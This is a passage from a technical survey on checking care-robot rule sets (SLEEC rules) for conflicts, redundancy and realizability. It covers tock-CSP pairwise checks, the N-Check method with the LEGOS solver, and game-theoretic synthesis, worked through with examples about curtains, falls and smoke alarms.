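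Two rules can also block each other while time continues to pass. In another drone example, the same battery warning leads one rule to require the drone to go home and another to require it to sound its alarm, with no deadline for either. FDR finds that neither event can ever happen. Getir Yaman and colleagues call this a timed deadlock and count it as a conflict too. In the everyday sense it would hardly be a conflict, since neither rule forbids the drone to do both. The deadlock arises because the model represents each rule as a process that, in its second stage, blocks every event the rule mentions except the one it currently requires. Under Feng and colleagues' definition of obedience, the drone would obey both rules by setting off for home and sounding its alarm at the same moment.

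The two processes must also agree about the user and the home. In the published definition, a third process stores the first value that either rule reads for each measure and supplies that value from then on. This prevents one rule from treating the user as dressed while the other treats them as undressed, but it also means that the check leaves out cases where the user undresses partway through. For example, a dressed user may ask the robot to open the curtains, then undress shortly before the deadline. If another rule forbids opening the curtains while the user is undressed, a robot that has waited can be left unable to obey both rules. In the check, the stored value still describes the user as dressed, so the second rule never applies and the pair passes. The paper's discussion of run times mentions measures that change from tick to tick, so the software may be more flexible than the definition.

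### The smoke alarm and the fall

Calinescu and colleagues use the pairwise method to find the clash between ALMI's two emergency rules. The smoke alarm rule, R2, sets a deadline of $D = 2$ minutes for the call, and the fall rule, R3, bans it for $P = 4$ minutes if the person does not assent. (The paper's discussion of the clash gives the ban as three minutes, but the rule itself says four, so the calculation takes four.)

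Suppose the alarm sounds $t$ minutes after the fall. The general condition for time windows that leave no moment to act then reduces to

$$t + D \le P.$$

With $D = 2$ and $P = 4$, the robot cannot obey all the rules if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. Calinescu and colleagues say that the rules clash if it sounds within three minutes, but that window is too long, since an alarm at minute 3 only delays the call.

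The two families of tools differ when a ban ends exactly at the robot's deadline. In tock-CSP, the ban ends with its last tock, so the robot can still obey both rules. Feng and colleagues count the last moment as part of the ban, which is why the formula has $\le$ and not $<$. The difference is a single tick, but it could confuse someone who tests both tools on round numbers.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. The condition becomes $t + 2 \le 1$, which no alarm after the fall can satisfy, so the case they describe disappears. The rules can still conflict if the events come in the opposite order. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds and the robot, which has two minutes to call, does not call immediately. If the user falls and refuses a call 90 seconds after the alarm, the one-minute ban ends 30 seconds after the robot's deadline.

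The same formula covers this case if $t$ is negative and the robot has not yet called. Here are both versions of the ban, with minutes counted from the fall.

| When the alarm sounds | When R2 requires the call | Time left under a four-minute ban | Time left under a one-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute after the fall | minute 1 to 3 | none | after minute 1 |
| 2 minutes after the fall | minute 2 to 4 | none | all of it |
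| 3 minutes after the fall | minute 3 to 5 | after minute 4 | all of it |
| 1½ minutes before the fall, no call yet | by minute ½ | none | none |

Shortening the ban further would not help, because the user can always fall just before the deadline. Even a one-second ban would then leave a robot that had waited until the last moment unable to comply. Getir Yaman and colleagues define two rules as free of conflict only if no sequence of events that the rules allow ends in a deadlock, so the repaired pair still conflicts. Under this definition, it makes no difference that the robot could have called as soon as the alarm sounded, though this does matter for realizability.

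The same reasoning applies to any obligation and prohibition that concern the same event and are triggered independently. The pairwise check is likely to report many such pairs, including some that would cause problems only for a slow robot.

### What the pairwise tools found, and how they scale

In the 2023 trial, Getir Yaman and colleagues checked nine rules for a dressing robot and found four conflicting pairs and two redundant rules. The check took under 30 seconds on a laptop. A rule is redundant if removing it would not change what the robot has to do. The 2025 trial used 21 rules for a similar robot. Experts in law, ethics, psychology and engineering wrote 14 of them, and the researchers added seven to test other parts of the language. The tool reported three conflicts and six redundancies, and the experts accepted all of them as genuine.

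The conflicts arose mainly because experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities. These tools match events between rules only by name, so if one rule requires SupportCalled and another forbids CallSupport, the tool treats the rules as unrelated. It also skips any pair of rules with no event in common, so it would never check the duty to stay with a fallen person against the duty to take the pan off the hob.

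Skipping pairs of rules that share no event saves a lot of work. The 21 rules form 210 pairs ($n(n-1)/2$ for $n$ rules), but only 49 of these shared an event. Getir Yaman and colleagues checked those 49 for conflicts and redundancy in under 40 minutes on a large server. Run times rose steeply when they lengthened all the deadlines. With deadlines eight times as long, the redundancy check on the 49 pairs had not finished after six hours.

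Long deadlines require more computation because the tool counts time in seconds and, at each tick, must allow for every combination of values the measures could take. A rule that gives the robot eight hours to report something to a nurse adds 28,800 ticks. The 2023 paper predicted that checking 100 to 200 rules would take no more than tens of minutes, which now looks optimistic unless the deadlines are short. The researchers suggested using a longer tick, equal to the greatest common factor of the time limits in the two rules, but had not built this into the tool.

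People who tried the tool liked checking the rules two at a time because a whole rule set was too much to take in at once, but some conflicts involve three rules. SLEEC rules can name a fallback with the word "otherwise". For example, a rule might say that after a fall the robot must call the nurse within two minutes, otherwise the user's daughter within two minutes more. A second rule forbids calling the nurse for an hour after a fall at night. A third forbids calling the daughter for an hour after a fall if she is on a night shift. The robot can obey any two of these rules together, but not all three if the user falls at night while the daughter is on shift.

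The robot can obey any two of these rules, but not all three on a night when the daughter is working. The pairwise check would detect only part of the problem. Comparing the first and third rules shows that the robot can no longer obey both if it lets the first two minutes pass without calling the nurse. The second rule forbids calling the nurse during those two minutes, but the check misses this because that rule is not in the comparison.

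### Giving a solver the whole rule set

Feng and colleagues' N-Check method (2024) considers all the rules together. Software called LEGOS-SLEEC carries it out. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version of the software, with an editor that catches spelling mistakes and undefined events as people type their rules.

N-Check translates the rules into a form of first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there is". Each kind of event becomes a class of objects, and every object has a time attached. If $r$ stands for a request to open the curtains and $o$ for an opening of them, the curtain rule becomes

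$$\forall r\,\bigl(\neg\,\mathit{underDressed}(r) \rightarrow \exists o\,(\mathit{time}(r) \le \mathit{time}(o) \le \mathit{time}(r)+30)\bigr).$$

The formula means that whenever a request arrives while the user is dressed, the curtains open within 30 minutes. It sets no limit on the number of requests or the length of the day. The solver, LEGOS, compares the times as numbers and does not step through the ticks between them, so a long deadline should add much less computation than it does for FDR.

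LEGOS looks for a trace, a collection of events, that makes all the formulas true. To rule out traces in which nothing happens, N-Check adds a statement that the trigger of one particular rule occurs and that the rule's condition holds. If LEGOS proves that no trace fits, the rule has a vacuous conflict: every trace that triggers it breaks some rule. In Feng and colleagues' example, one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request from a dressed user, and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request. The two rules about what to do when the user says good morning also have a vacuous conflict.

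A backup duty, such as reporting a missed tablet reminder, also fails if it is written as a separate rule. Putting both duties in one rule with "otherwise" avoids the problem. If the rule is that the robot must give the reminder by eight o'clock, otherwise report to the nurse, a trace in which it misses the deadline and then reports obeys the rule. However, the robot is then allowed to skip the reminder every evening as long as it reports each time.

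### Forced and blocked duties

ALMI's rules have no vacuous conflict, because smoke alarms and falls usually happen on different days. The clash between R2 and R3 is a situational conflict, in which the robot has broken no rule so far, but an event triggers another rule and from then on no possible continuation obeys all the rules. The description of the situation can also fix later measures, such as the user staying undressed for the next half hour, but it leaves the robot's later actions open.

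Searching for such a situation directly is difficult because the solver would have to find a past for which every possible future fails. N-Check instead looks for a sign of trouble that is already present when the trigger occurs. It classifies the robot's current duties and prohibitions as follows.

- A requirement is active from its trigger until the robot fulfils or violates it.
- An active requirement is forced if the robot has no other way left to obey the rule. If the rule has no "otherwise", this is true from the start.
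- A duty to do $e$ by time $x$ is blocked if a forced prohibition of $e$ lasts until $x$ or later. A prohibition of $e$ until time $y$ is blocked if there is a forced duty to do $e$ by $y$ or earlier.

If an event triggers a rule whose response is already blocked, N-Check reports a situational conflict. In ALMI's case, the ban on calling is forced because it has no alternative, and it blocks the duty to call whenever $t + D \le P$. The version with the one-minute ban still fails, because a fall late in the two minutes triggers a prohibition while the robot has a forced duty to call.

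The rules about the nurse and the daughter show why N-Check needs the idea of a forced duty. Normally the robot is not forced to call the nurse, because it can call the daughter later instead. When the daughter is on shift, the third rule blocks that later call. Calling the nurse is then the only option left, but the second rule blocks that too. The definitions are circular, because whether a duty is forced depends on which duties are blocked, and whether a duty is blocked depends on which are forced. N-Check handles this by using LEGOS to expand the definitions one step at a time, only as far as a particular case requires.

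Feng and colleagues prove that every conflict found in this way is real. The method misses some, however, which they call transitive conflicts. Their example is an abstract one with four rules, and a household version might look like this:

1. The robot must open the curtains within five minutes of the user waking.
2. It must not open them for the first four minutes after the user wakes.
3. It must start dressing the user within three minutes of the user waking.
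4. It must not open the curtains for ten minutes after dressing starts.

The first two rules leave only the fifth minute for opening the curtains. The third requires dressing to start by minute 3, and the fourth then keeps the curtains closed until at least minute 10. So once the user wakes, the robot cannot avoid breaking a rule. But the only prohibition in force at that moment ends at minute 4, so it does not block any duty. N-Check can report a conflict between the first and fourth rules once dressing has started, but it does not detect that a violation was already unavoidable when the user woke.

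Feng and colleagues' tool omits transitive situational conflicts from its search by design. Their claim that it supplies a proof of correctness when it finds no fault is therefore too strong for situational conflicts.

### Redundant, over-strict and insufficient rules

N-Check runs three more checks. Each is a question about whether a certain kind of trace exists, as is the check for vacuous conflicts.

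| Check | What LEGOS looks for | When there is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | a trace that triggers the rule and obeys every rule | if it finds none |
| Situational conflict | a history without violations in which an event triggers a rule whose response is blocked | if it finds one |
| Redundancy | a trace that obeys all the other rules but breaks this one | if it finds none |
| Over-restriction | a trace that achieves a stated purpose and obeys every rule | if it finds none |
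| Insufficiency | a trace that obeys every rule but in which a stated concern arises | if it finds one |

The redundancy check can find redundant rules that comparing rules in pairs would miss. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. A second requires it to signal immediately that it will open them, and a third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third together make the first unnecessary, although neither does so alone. If the third rule allowed 40 minutes, the first would no longer be redundant. Redundant rules do no harm at first, but somebody may later change one rule and forget the other, which could create a conflict.

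The pairwise tools and N-Check can also give different results about which of two rules is redundant. In SLEECVAL's example, one rule requires the robot to finish dressing the user and another requires it to finish within two minutes. In tock-CSP, a response without a time limit can come at any later time, so the first rule is weaker and redundant. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, a response without a time limit must be immediate, so the first rule is stricter and the second is redundant. A team that uses N-Check alongside a pairwise tool would benefit from giving every response a time limit.

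To check for over-restriction, the rule writers state something the robot must be able to do. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the robot should be able to stay with a fallen user for 30 minutes. One rule requires it to call support within ten minutes of the fall, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. The robot must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so no trace that obeys both rules achieves the purpose. Calinescu and colleagues used the same check to find a fault in R3 that affects unconscious users.

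To check for insufficiency, the rule writers describe something that should never happen, and LEGOS looks for a way it could happen while the robot obeys every rule. Both checks cover only the purposes and concerns that somebody has thought of. If nobody on the team worries about the robot filming visitors, for example, a clean result doesn't show whether the rules prevent it.

### From a proof to an explanation

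LEGOS can show the rule writers any trace it finds. But when it proves that no trace exists, it can show them only a list of logical steps, which few lawyers or carers could follow. N-Check turns that list into an explanation by linking it back to the words of the rules.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with abstract events, but the example is easy to adapt. One rule requires the robot to call support within ten minutes of a fall. Another requires it to call support within 20 minutes of a fall if the user is distressed. To test whether the second rule is redundant, LEGOS assumes that the robot obeys the first and breaks the second, and reasons like this:

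1. Since the robot breaks the second rule, there is a fall, at some time $f$, with no call between $f$ and $f + 20$.
2. Since it obeys the first rule, there is a call between $f$ and $f + 10$.
3. These two statements contradict each other.

LEGOS records which earlier steps each new step relies on. N-Check works backwards from the contradiction to find and highlight the parts of the rules that produced it, which here are the fall, the call and the two time limits. It does not highlight the condition about distress because the contradiction does not depend on it. This shows the reader that the second rule is redundant whatever state the user is in.

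The tool diagnoses a situational conflict in two runs. The first finds the situation, such as a refused call followed by a smoke alarm. The second takes that situation as given and uses LEGOS to search for a way to continue without breaking a rule. LEGOS proves that there is none, and the tool traces the proof back to the clauses that conflict. The rule writers receive both an account of what happened and the conflicting clauses.

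The first version of the software made this information hard to find because it printed the value of every measure at every moment, and the case studies had 25 measures on average. The version by Kolyakov and colleagues shows only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules, which cut the number from 15 to 3 for an ALMI conflict. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor tried both versions, and all four understood and resolved faults faster with the new one. However, each of them used the two versions on different rule sets, and the new editor also saves typing, so the clearer explanations may account for only part of the improvement.

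Users of the pairwise tools also wanted something more readable than FDR's lists of events. Calinescu and colleagues report that a companion tool now uses a large language model to help people understand and repair conflicts.

### Nine rule sets

Feng and colleagues tested N-Check on nine rule sets containing 233 rules. Two were for care robots, ALMI and DressAssist. The others included rule sets for a drone that treats diseased trees, a robot that helps with triage in an emergency department, and a program that checks data-processing agreements.

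| Fault | ALMI (39 rules) | DressAssist (31 rules) | All nine sets (233 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Over-restriction | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Insufficiency, judged relevant | 1 | 1 | 38 |
| Insufficiency, judged spurious | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The counts by type are the most reliable. They add up to 68 relevant faults, but the paper's abstract gives 62, and Kolyakov and colleagues give 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules.

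The rule writers had already met to review their rules by hand, which probably explains why no vacuous conflicts remained. An older tool, AutoCheck, confirmed that there were none. The review missed the 20 situational conflicts because each involved only two or three rules and depended on particular values of two or three measures, out of between 20 and 33. A reader would have had to think of exactly the right combination. N-Check analysed each rule set in less than 50 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

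Eight people wrote the rules and judged whether the faults mattered: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. All eight co-authored the paper, but the team kept them separate from the people who developed the method. The only faults they dismissed as spurious were insufficiencies in which the concern itself was worded too broadly. Some of the other faults needed real discussion, for example about whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that monitor their health.

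They accepted all 20 situational conflicts, which is less remarkable because N-Check reports a conflict only when it can prove that one exists. The number of conflicts it missed is more important, but remains unknown because the study had no independent list of the conflicts in these rule sets to compare with its results. Many of the systems were also mature enough for their designers to have fixed the obvious problems already.

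The number of conflicts varied a good deal between rule sets, and sets with few exceptions did not always have many conflicts. A system that monitors drivers' attention had eight conflicts and only three exceptions in its 28 rules, while DressAssist had one conflict and 39 exceptions. Two other sets had just four exceptions each and no situational conflicts.

### A second solver

LEGOS is a specialised solver, and Mohamed, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers*, compared it with cvc5, a general-purpose one, on problems generated from SLEEC rules. General-purpose solvers tend to struggle with "for every" and "there is", so the researchers replaced these with operations on finite sets. Let $\sigma(\varphi, S)$ be the set of those members of $S$ for which $\varphi$ is true. Then

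$$\text{every member of } S \text{ satisfies } \varphi \iff \sigma(\varphi, S) = S,$$

$$\text{some member of } S \text{ satisfies } \varphi \iff \sigma(\varphi, S) \neq \emptyset.$$

For example, "the robot answered every request in time" can be written as "the set of requests the robot answered in time equals the set of all requests." This approach outperformed the other ways of handling quantifiers that the researchers tried when a trace existed, and it was competitive with LEGOS when none existed.

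Mohamed and colleagues also identify kinds of formula on which their procedure is certain to finish, including those that use only "for every", those that use only "there is", and those in which "there is" comes before "for every". SLEEC obligations have the opposite order. In the curtain rule, for example, for every request there is an opening. Each event can then require another, so the search might never end. The researchers report that cvc5 nevertheless handled such problems well in their experiments.

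Having two solvers also lets people check one against the other. If LEGOS proves that no trace obeys a set of rules and cvc5 produces one that does, either one of the solvers contains a mistake or somebody mistranslated the rules for it.

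## Realizability: whether the robot can comply whatever happens

A solver that looks for a trace that obeys the rules chooses the user's actions as well as the robot's. If the robot can follow the rules only when the user is dressed, the solver picks a trace in which the user is dressed. A real robot controls only its own actions and has to respond to whatever the user, the smoke alarm and the telephone do.

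A specification is useless if no device can implement it, and one easily overlooked way to write such a specification is to prescribe how the rest of the world will behave. *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems* (Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, 1989) analysed this fault, which a realizable rule set does not have.

### A game between the robot and its surroundings

Realizability is easiest to define as a game between the robot and the environment, which is everything the robot does not control, including the user. The designer must first divide the events and measures between the two players. Requests, falls, alarms and the measure underDressed belong to the environment, while OpenCurtain and the call to emergency support belong to the robot.

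The game proceeds in rounds. In round $i$ the environment makes a move $x_i$, which settles which of its events happen and what value each measure has. The robot then replies with a move $y_i$, which settles what it does. Together the moves build up a trace, and the robot wins if the trace obeys every rule. A strategy is a function $f$ that tells the robot what to do on the basis of what has happened so far:

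$$y_i = f(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_i).$$

The rules are realizable if a single strategy $f$ lets the robot satisfy them for every sequence of environment moves that the designer's assumptions allow.

The game treats the user as an opponent because a guarantee should hold even when the user's actions make it hardest for the robot to comply. A user can cause this difficulty without meaning to, for example by asking for the curtains and then spending half an hour looking for a shirt.

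Whether a robot can always comply with a rule may depend on who moves first in each round. According to Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, the environment moved first when Büchi and Landweber solved the problem as a game in 1969, so the system saw its current input before it replied. In *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019) let the system move first. Their example is a rule that the environment sends a signal exactly when the system does. A system that moves second can comply by copying the environment, but one that moves first cannot guarantee compliance, because the environment can do the opposite. A care robot that reads its camera and acts at once moves second. If the picture is several seconds old when the arm reaches the curtain, the robot has in effect moved first.

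In practice, a robot and its surroundings do not take turns. Abadi and colleagues let the environment act whenever it likes, and point out that if it never stops acting, the system could be kept from ever doing anything. If every new order interrupts a care robot, a user who never stops giving orders has the same effect. The designer can exclude such cases with a fairness condition, under which a robot that is always ready to act eventually gets its turn.

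### Three questions that sound alike

Let $\varphi(x, y)$ mean that the environment's moves $x$ and the robot's moves $y$ together make a trace that obeys every rule.

| Question | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Does some trace obey the rules? | $\exists x\,\exists y\;\varphi(x,y)$ |
| For every future, does some response obey them? | $\forall x\,\exists y\;\varphi(x,y)$ |
| Does one strategy obey them for every future? | $\exists f\,\forall x\;\varphi(x,f(x))$ |

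The top line is consistency and the bottom line is realizability. A yes on any line implies a yes on every line above it, but not necessarily on those below it.

In *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, Pnueli (2006) recalls that Wolper and Emerson each tried to derive programs from temporal logic around 1981 and concluded that a specification is realizable if and only if it is satisfiable, meaning that its rules are consistent. Programs derived this way are acceptable only when the environment cooperates fully.

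The difference between the middle line and the bottom one is less obvious. Suppose a robot must announce at nine o'clock whether it will open the curtains at half past nine, and must then do what it announced. At half past nine it must open them if the user is dressed and leave them closed otherwise.

| Announcement at nine | User dressed at half past | User undressed at half past |
|---|---|---|
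| "I will open them" | obeys every rule | breaks a rule |
| "I will leave them closed" | breaks a rule | obeys every rule |

Each column contains an announcement that works, so for every future some response obeys the rules. But the robot has to choose a row at nine, before it knows which column will apply, and neither row works in every column, so no strategy guarantees that it will comply. Pnueli gives a two-signal rule with the same fault and remarks that fulfilling it "requires clairvoyance". The robot needs permission to make a conditional announcement, such as "I will open them if you are dressed by then".

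Knowing the user's habits perfectly would not necessarily help the robot. If a contrary user gets dressed only when the robot has said that the curtains will stay closed, the robot could know this with certainty and still break a rule whichever announcement it made. Abadi and colleagues define a weaker kind of realizability for an implementer who knows exactly how the environment will react to any action. They prove that it coincides with ordinary realizability for a very broad class of specifications, and the only exceptions they know of look artificial. The proof uses Donald Martin's theorem that one of the two players always has a winning strategy in games of this class. So if the robot cannot guarantee compliance, the user and the surroundings can behave in a way that forces a breach however the robot replies.

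### The curtain game

Take the curtain rule without its exception, alongside a strict privacy rule.

- Request rule: the robot opens the curtains within 30 minutes of a request.
- Privacy rule: the robot never opens the curtains while the user is undressed.

These rules are consistent. If a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened and the robot opens them, the trace triggers the request rule and satisfies both rules. But the rules are not realizable, because a user can ask while undressed and stay undressed for the next 30 minutes, and then the robot cannot obey both. This is clear without a calculation, so the example makes it easier to follow a method that also works on rule sets too large to check by eye.

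Suppose the user and the robot move once every ten minutes, with the user going first. After a request at minute 0, the robot has four chances to open the curtains in time, at minutes 0, 10, 20 and 30. Only the number of chances left matters from the past, so the game needs four states besides a breach: idle (no request is waiting), three chances left, two left and one left. A second request during the wait adds no new requirement, because opening the curtains by the first deadline answers both.

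This is a safety game, meaning that the robot loses at the moment of a breach and wins by avoiding one for ever. To solve it, start with every state in which the robot has not yet broken a rule and discard those from which the environment can force trouble. For any set of states $Y$, let

$$\mathrm{Pre}(Y) = \{\,s \mid \text{for every } x \text{ there is a } y \text{ with } \mathrm{next}(s,x,y) \in Y\,\}.$$

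Here $\mathrm{next}(s,x,y)$ is the state that follows $s$ after the moves $x$ and $y$. In words, $\mathrm{Pre}(Y)$ contains the states from which the robot can reach $Y$ in one round whatever the environment does. Pnueli calls this operator the controlled predecessor. With $S$ for the set of states without a breach, the calculation is

$$W_0 = S, \qquad W_{k+1} = S \cap \mathrm{Pre}(W_k),$$

and it stops when a pass changes nothing.

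| Pass | States that remain | State that drops out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | idle, three left, two left, one left | |
| 1 | idle, three left, two left | One left: if the user is undressed, opening breaks the privacy rule and waiting breaks the request rule. |
| 2 | idle, three left | Two left: if the user is undressed, the robot has to wait, and then has one chance left. |
| 3 | idle | Three left: the robot again has to wait, and then has two chances left. |
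| 4 | none | Idle: an undressed user asks, and the robot has to wait with three chances left. |

A fifth pass changes nothing, so the final set is empty. Mathematicians call it the greatest fixed point of the operation, because it is the largest set that another pass leaves unchanged. Since it is empty, the robot has no winning strategy from any state, including idle, where the day begins. Idle stays in the set until the fourth pass because the user has to be undressed at four successive moments to force the breach.

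Every pass either drops a state or ends the calculation, so the calculation always finishes. If the starting state survives, the result also contains a strategy in which the robot responds to whatever the environment does with a reply that leads to a surviving state.

### How an assumption changes the game

We can also assume that after every request, the user is dressed at at least one of the steps up to minute 20. This removes one of the environment's moves, because a user who was undressed at minutes 0 and 10 must be dressed at minute 20. The states must now record whether the user has been dressed at any step since the request.

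If the user was dressed at some point and the robot did not open the curtains then, the assumption is already satisfied and does not guarantee another chance. The user may undress and stay undressed until the deadline, so these states are removed one after another, as before. The idle state remains, and so do the states in which the user has been undressed ever since the request, because the robot will still get a chance. The winning strategy is to open the curtains at the first step at which the user is dressed. A robot that waits until minute 30 will obey the rules on many days, but it does not have a winning strategy.

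If the designer assumes only that the user gets dressed sooner or later, the rules are still unrealizable, because the user may get dressed at minute 40, after the deadline. Kress-Gazit and Torfah give a similar example without a deadline. A device that controls access to a shared resource must eventually grant each request but must not grant one while an outside signal is off. These rules are consistent but unrealizable, because the signal can stay off forever. Assuming that the signal always comes back on makes them realizable, but only because the requests have no deadline.

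The order of moves matters here as well. If the robot must choose between opening the curtains and waiting before it knows whether the user is dressed, the user can be undressed whenever it chooses to open them and dressed whenever it chooses to wait. If the robot keeps waiting, the user satisfies the assumption but the robot still misses the deadline. A designer who models the camera as instant when the real one lags could therefore prove something that is false of the real robot.

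### How an exception changes the game

In the version by Feng and colleagues, a request creates no duty if the user is undressed when it arrives. The robot still can't guarantee compliance from the three waiting states, because a dressed user can make a request, then undress and stay undressed until after the deadline. It can guarantee compliance from the idle state, because it opens the curtains at once if the user is dressed when a request arrives and has no duty otherwise. So the exception makes the rules realizable without any assumption about the user, provided the robot never leaves a request waiting.

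That condition is hard for a mobile robot to meet. If the robot needs even one step to cross the room, the user can ask while dressed and be undressed by the time it arrives, and idle is no longer an option either. The designer could assume that the user stays dressed until the robot reaches the window. Otherwise the rule has to change so that it depends on the user's state when the robot is ready to open the curtains. Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest a similar repair for the shared resource, in which requests wait while the signal is off and are granted once it comes on.

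The fuller curtain rule quoted in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* has a further exception, under which the robot opens the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed. Adding this exception to the game without changing the privacy rule brings back the original problem. If a user asks for the curtains to be opened while undressed and highly distressed, and stays that way, the robot has no response that obeys both rules. Whoever adds an exception to one rule should check whether other rules need it too.

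### Why a conflict check can give a different answer

A situational conflict is a reachable situation in which no rule has been broken yet, but every continuation breaks at least one. A rule set can have either this fault or unrealizability without the other.

The definition of a situational conflict leaves all later events open, including the user's actions. Under the rule "when medication is due, it is taken within 30 minutes", if a tablet falls due at minute 0, the user could take it at minute 10, and that continuation would obey the rule. The rule can still be obeyed at every point before a dose is overdue, and nothing in the rule set forbids taking tablets, so there is no situational conflict.

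In the game, however, taking the tablet is the user's move. If the tablet is due at minute 0 and the user declines it, the rule is broken at minute 30 whatever the robot does. Abadi and colleagues state the general principle that a specification is unrealizable if and only if it constrains the environment. The medication rule is in effect an instruction to the patient, although it is listed as a rule for the robot.

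Feng and colleagues leave later events open to show that a conflict arises however the system responds. That makes sense if all those events are the system's responses, but their language lists events and measures without recording who controls them. To check realizability, someone has to divide the events between the robot and its environment, and some are hard to place. For example, whether the robot finishes dressing the user depends on both of them. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, handle such cases by splitting each action: the robot controls when it starts, and the environment determines whether it succeeds. The same split turns the medication rule into one the robot can follow: "when medication is due, offer it within 30 minutes". Assuming that the patient always swallows the tablet would also make the old rule realizable, but patients are entitled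 to refuse.

ALMI's two rules about emergency calls show the opposite difference. After the repair, the robot must call within two minutes of a smoke alarm, and must not call for one minute after finding a person on the floor who refuses the call. These rules still have a situational conflict, because a robot that puts off its call may then find a fallen person who refuses it. But the robot does not have to wait, and its strategy is to call at the first permitted moment after the alarm. This strategy has to be checked in two cases.

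1. No ban applies when the alarm sounds. The robot calls at once, and a later fall cannot undo a call it has already made.
2. A ban applies when the alarm sounds. The ban started at most one minute earlier, or at that very moment, so it ends no more than one minute after the alarm. The robot calls as soon as it ends, with about a minute to spare.

The strategy therefore wins as long as no new ban begins during the wait, but one can begin if fall events can recur. For example, if the alarm and a refused fall both come at minute 0, the ban lasts until minute 1. If the robot then registers another fall and another refusal at minute 1, the ban extends to minute 2. The deadline is also minute 2, and the ban includes its last moment, so the robot is never allowed to call before the deadline or at it. If the ban excluded its last moment, one more fall event just before minute 2 would still block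 the call.

A single fall could cause this if the software raises a new fall event whenever the camera recognises a person on the floor, because these events would keep renewing the ban for as long as the person lies there. If fall events are assumed to be at least two minutes apart, the strategy works again, because the robot has a free minute after each ban. The programmers would have to make that assumption true, for example by having the software raise only one event per fall.

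| Rules | Situational conflict? | Realizable? |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet taken within 30 minutes | no | no |
| Emergency calls, four-minute ban | yes | no |
| Emergency calls, one-minute ban, falls at least two minutes apart | yes | yes |
| Emergency calls, one-minute ban, falls can recur at any time | yes | no |

For a robot that has not yet been built, the last column is the more useful of the two, because the designer can choose the robot's strategy. If a conflict arises only when the robot delays, the designer can avoid it by building a robot that acts promptly. The conflict check still shows which delays are dangerous, which matters if someone else writes the software that decides when to act.

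A realizability check can also miss conflicts. Suppose one rule requires the robot to close the curtains within a minute of starting to dress the user, and another forbids it to touch them for ten minutes after starting. The two rules contradict each other whenever they apply, but they are realizable because the robot can comply by never dressing anyone. The check for vacuous conflicts catches this fault. If the environment can trigger a rule at any time, as with a fall, the robot can't avoid the rule this way, so a realizable rule set has no vacuous conflicts involving that rule.

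### What the calculation costs

The mathematician Alonzo Church posed the problem for circuits in 1957. Given a formula that relates a circuit's inputs to its outputs, is there a circuit that satisfies the formula for every possible input, and can one construct it? Finkbeiner traces the first solutions to 1969, when Büchi and Landweber used games and Michael Rabin used automata that read infinite trees. Both methods were too slow to be practical because translating formulas in the specification language of the time into automata takes time that grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Larry Stockmeyer wrote in 1974 that attempts to find an efficient algorithm were "foredoomed".

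Temporal logic reduced the computation time in the 1980s, but it was still high. The standard reference, *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989), treats the environment as an adversary and gives a method that takes doubly exponential time. Pnueli attributes one exponential to translating the formula into an automaton that may have several possible next states, and the other to converting that into an automaton with only one. No method can avoid doubly exponential time in general, because realizability for linear temporal logic is complete for the complexity class 2EXPTIME. The function $2^{2^n}$ illustrates the growth, rising from 65,536 for $n=4$ to about 4.3 billion for $n=5$ and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for $n=6$. Pnueli says that the result discouraged further research for a long time.

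Several people had arrived at the idea of realizability at about the same time. Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Fair Realizability and Synthesis* credits Dill and Wong-Toi as well as the two teams of 1989. Lamport reports that Abadi remembers borrowing the word from intuitionistic logic and noticing the link with infinite games after seeing a logic journal article about them. Abadi and colleagues also found that realizability is harder to check than consistency. For rules in the form of finite-state machines with conditions on what must eventually happen, they could decide realizability in exponential time and showed that it is at least as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory. Checking the same rules for consistency needs only logarithmic memory on a machine that may guess.

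Most care robots' rules are easier to check. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, every response has a time limit, so any violation happens at a definite moment and the game is a safety game, like the one with the curtains. Once the states are listed, solving such a game takes time proportional to its size, but there can be very many states. The curtain rule needs four states with ten-minute steps. With one-second steps it needs 1,801, one for idle and one for each possible number of remaining chances to respond. Ten independent rules like this need $4^{10}$ states with ten-minute steps, about a million, and $1{,}801^{10}$ with one-second steps, about $3.6 \times 10^{32}$.

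Programs can handle this many states, up to a point, by using formulas that represent whole sets of states instead of listing each one. Longer time steps also help, but they can hide the problem the designer is looking for. For example, a model with ten-minute steps would not show the clash between a two-minute deadline and a one-minute ban.

### GR(1): a cheaper kind of formula

Some duties have no deadline, so a robot might have to keep the kitchen tidy in the long run or carry out every request eventually. In *Unsynthesizable Cores*, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014) describe a robot that has to reach a goal at the far end of a workspace but must not enter one of the rooms on the way while it senses a person. If it always senses a person, it can move around the other rooms forever without breaking a safety rule, but never reach the goal. They call this livelock, in contrast to deadlock, in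 which the robot has no permitted move left.

A natural response is to assume that the way is clear from time to time. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, developed an efficient method for specifications built on assumptions of that form. The class is called generalised reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), and its central formula is

$$(GF\,p_1 \land \dots \land GF\,p_m) \rightarrow (GF\,q_1 \land \dots \land GF\,q_n).$$

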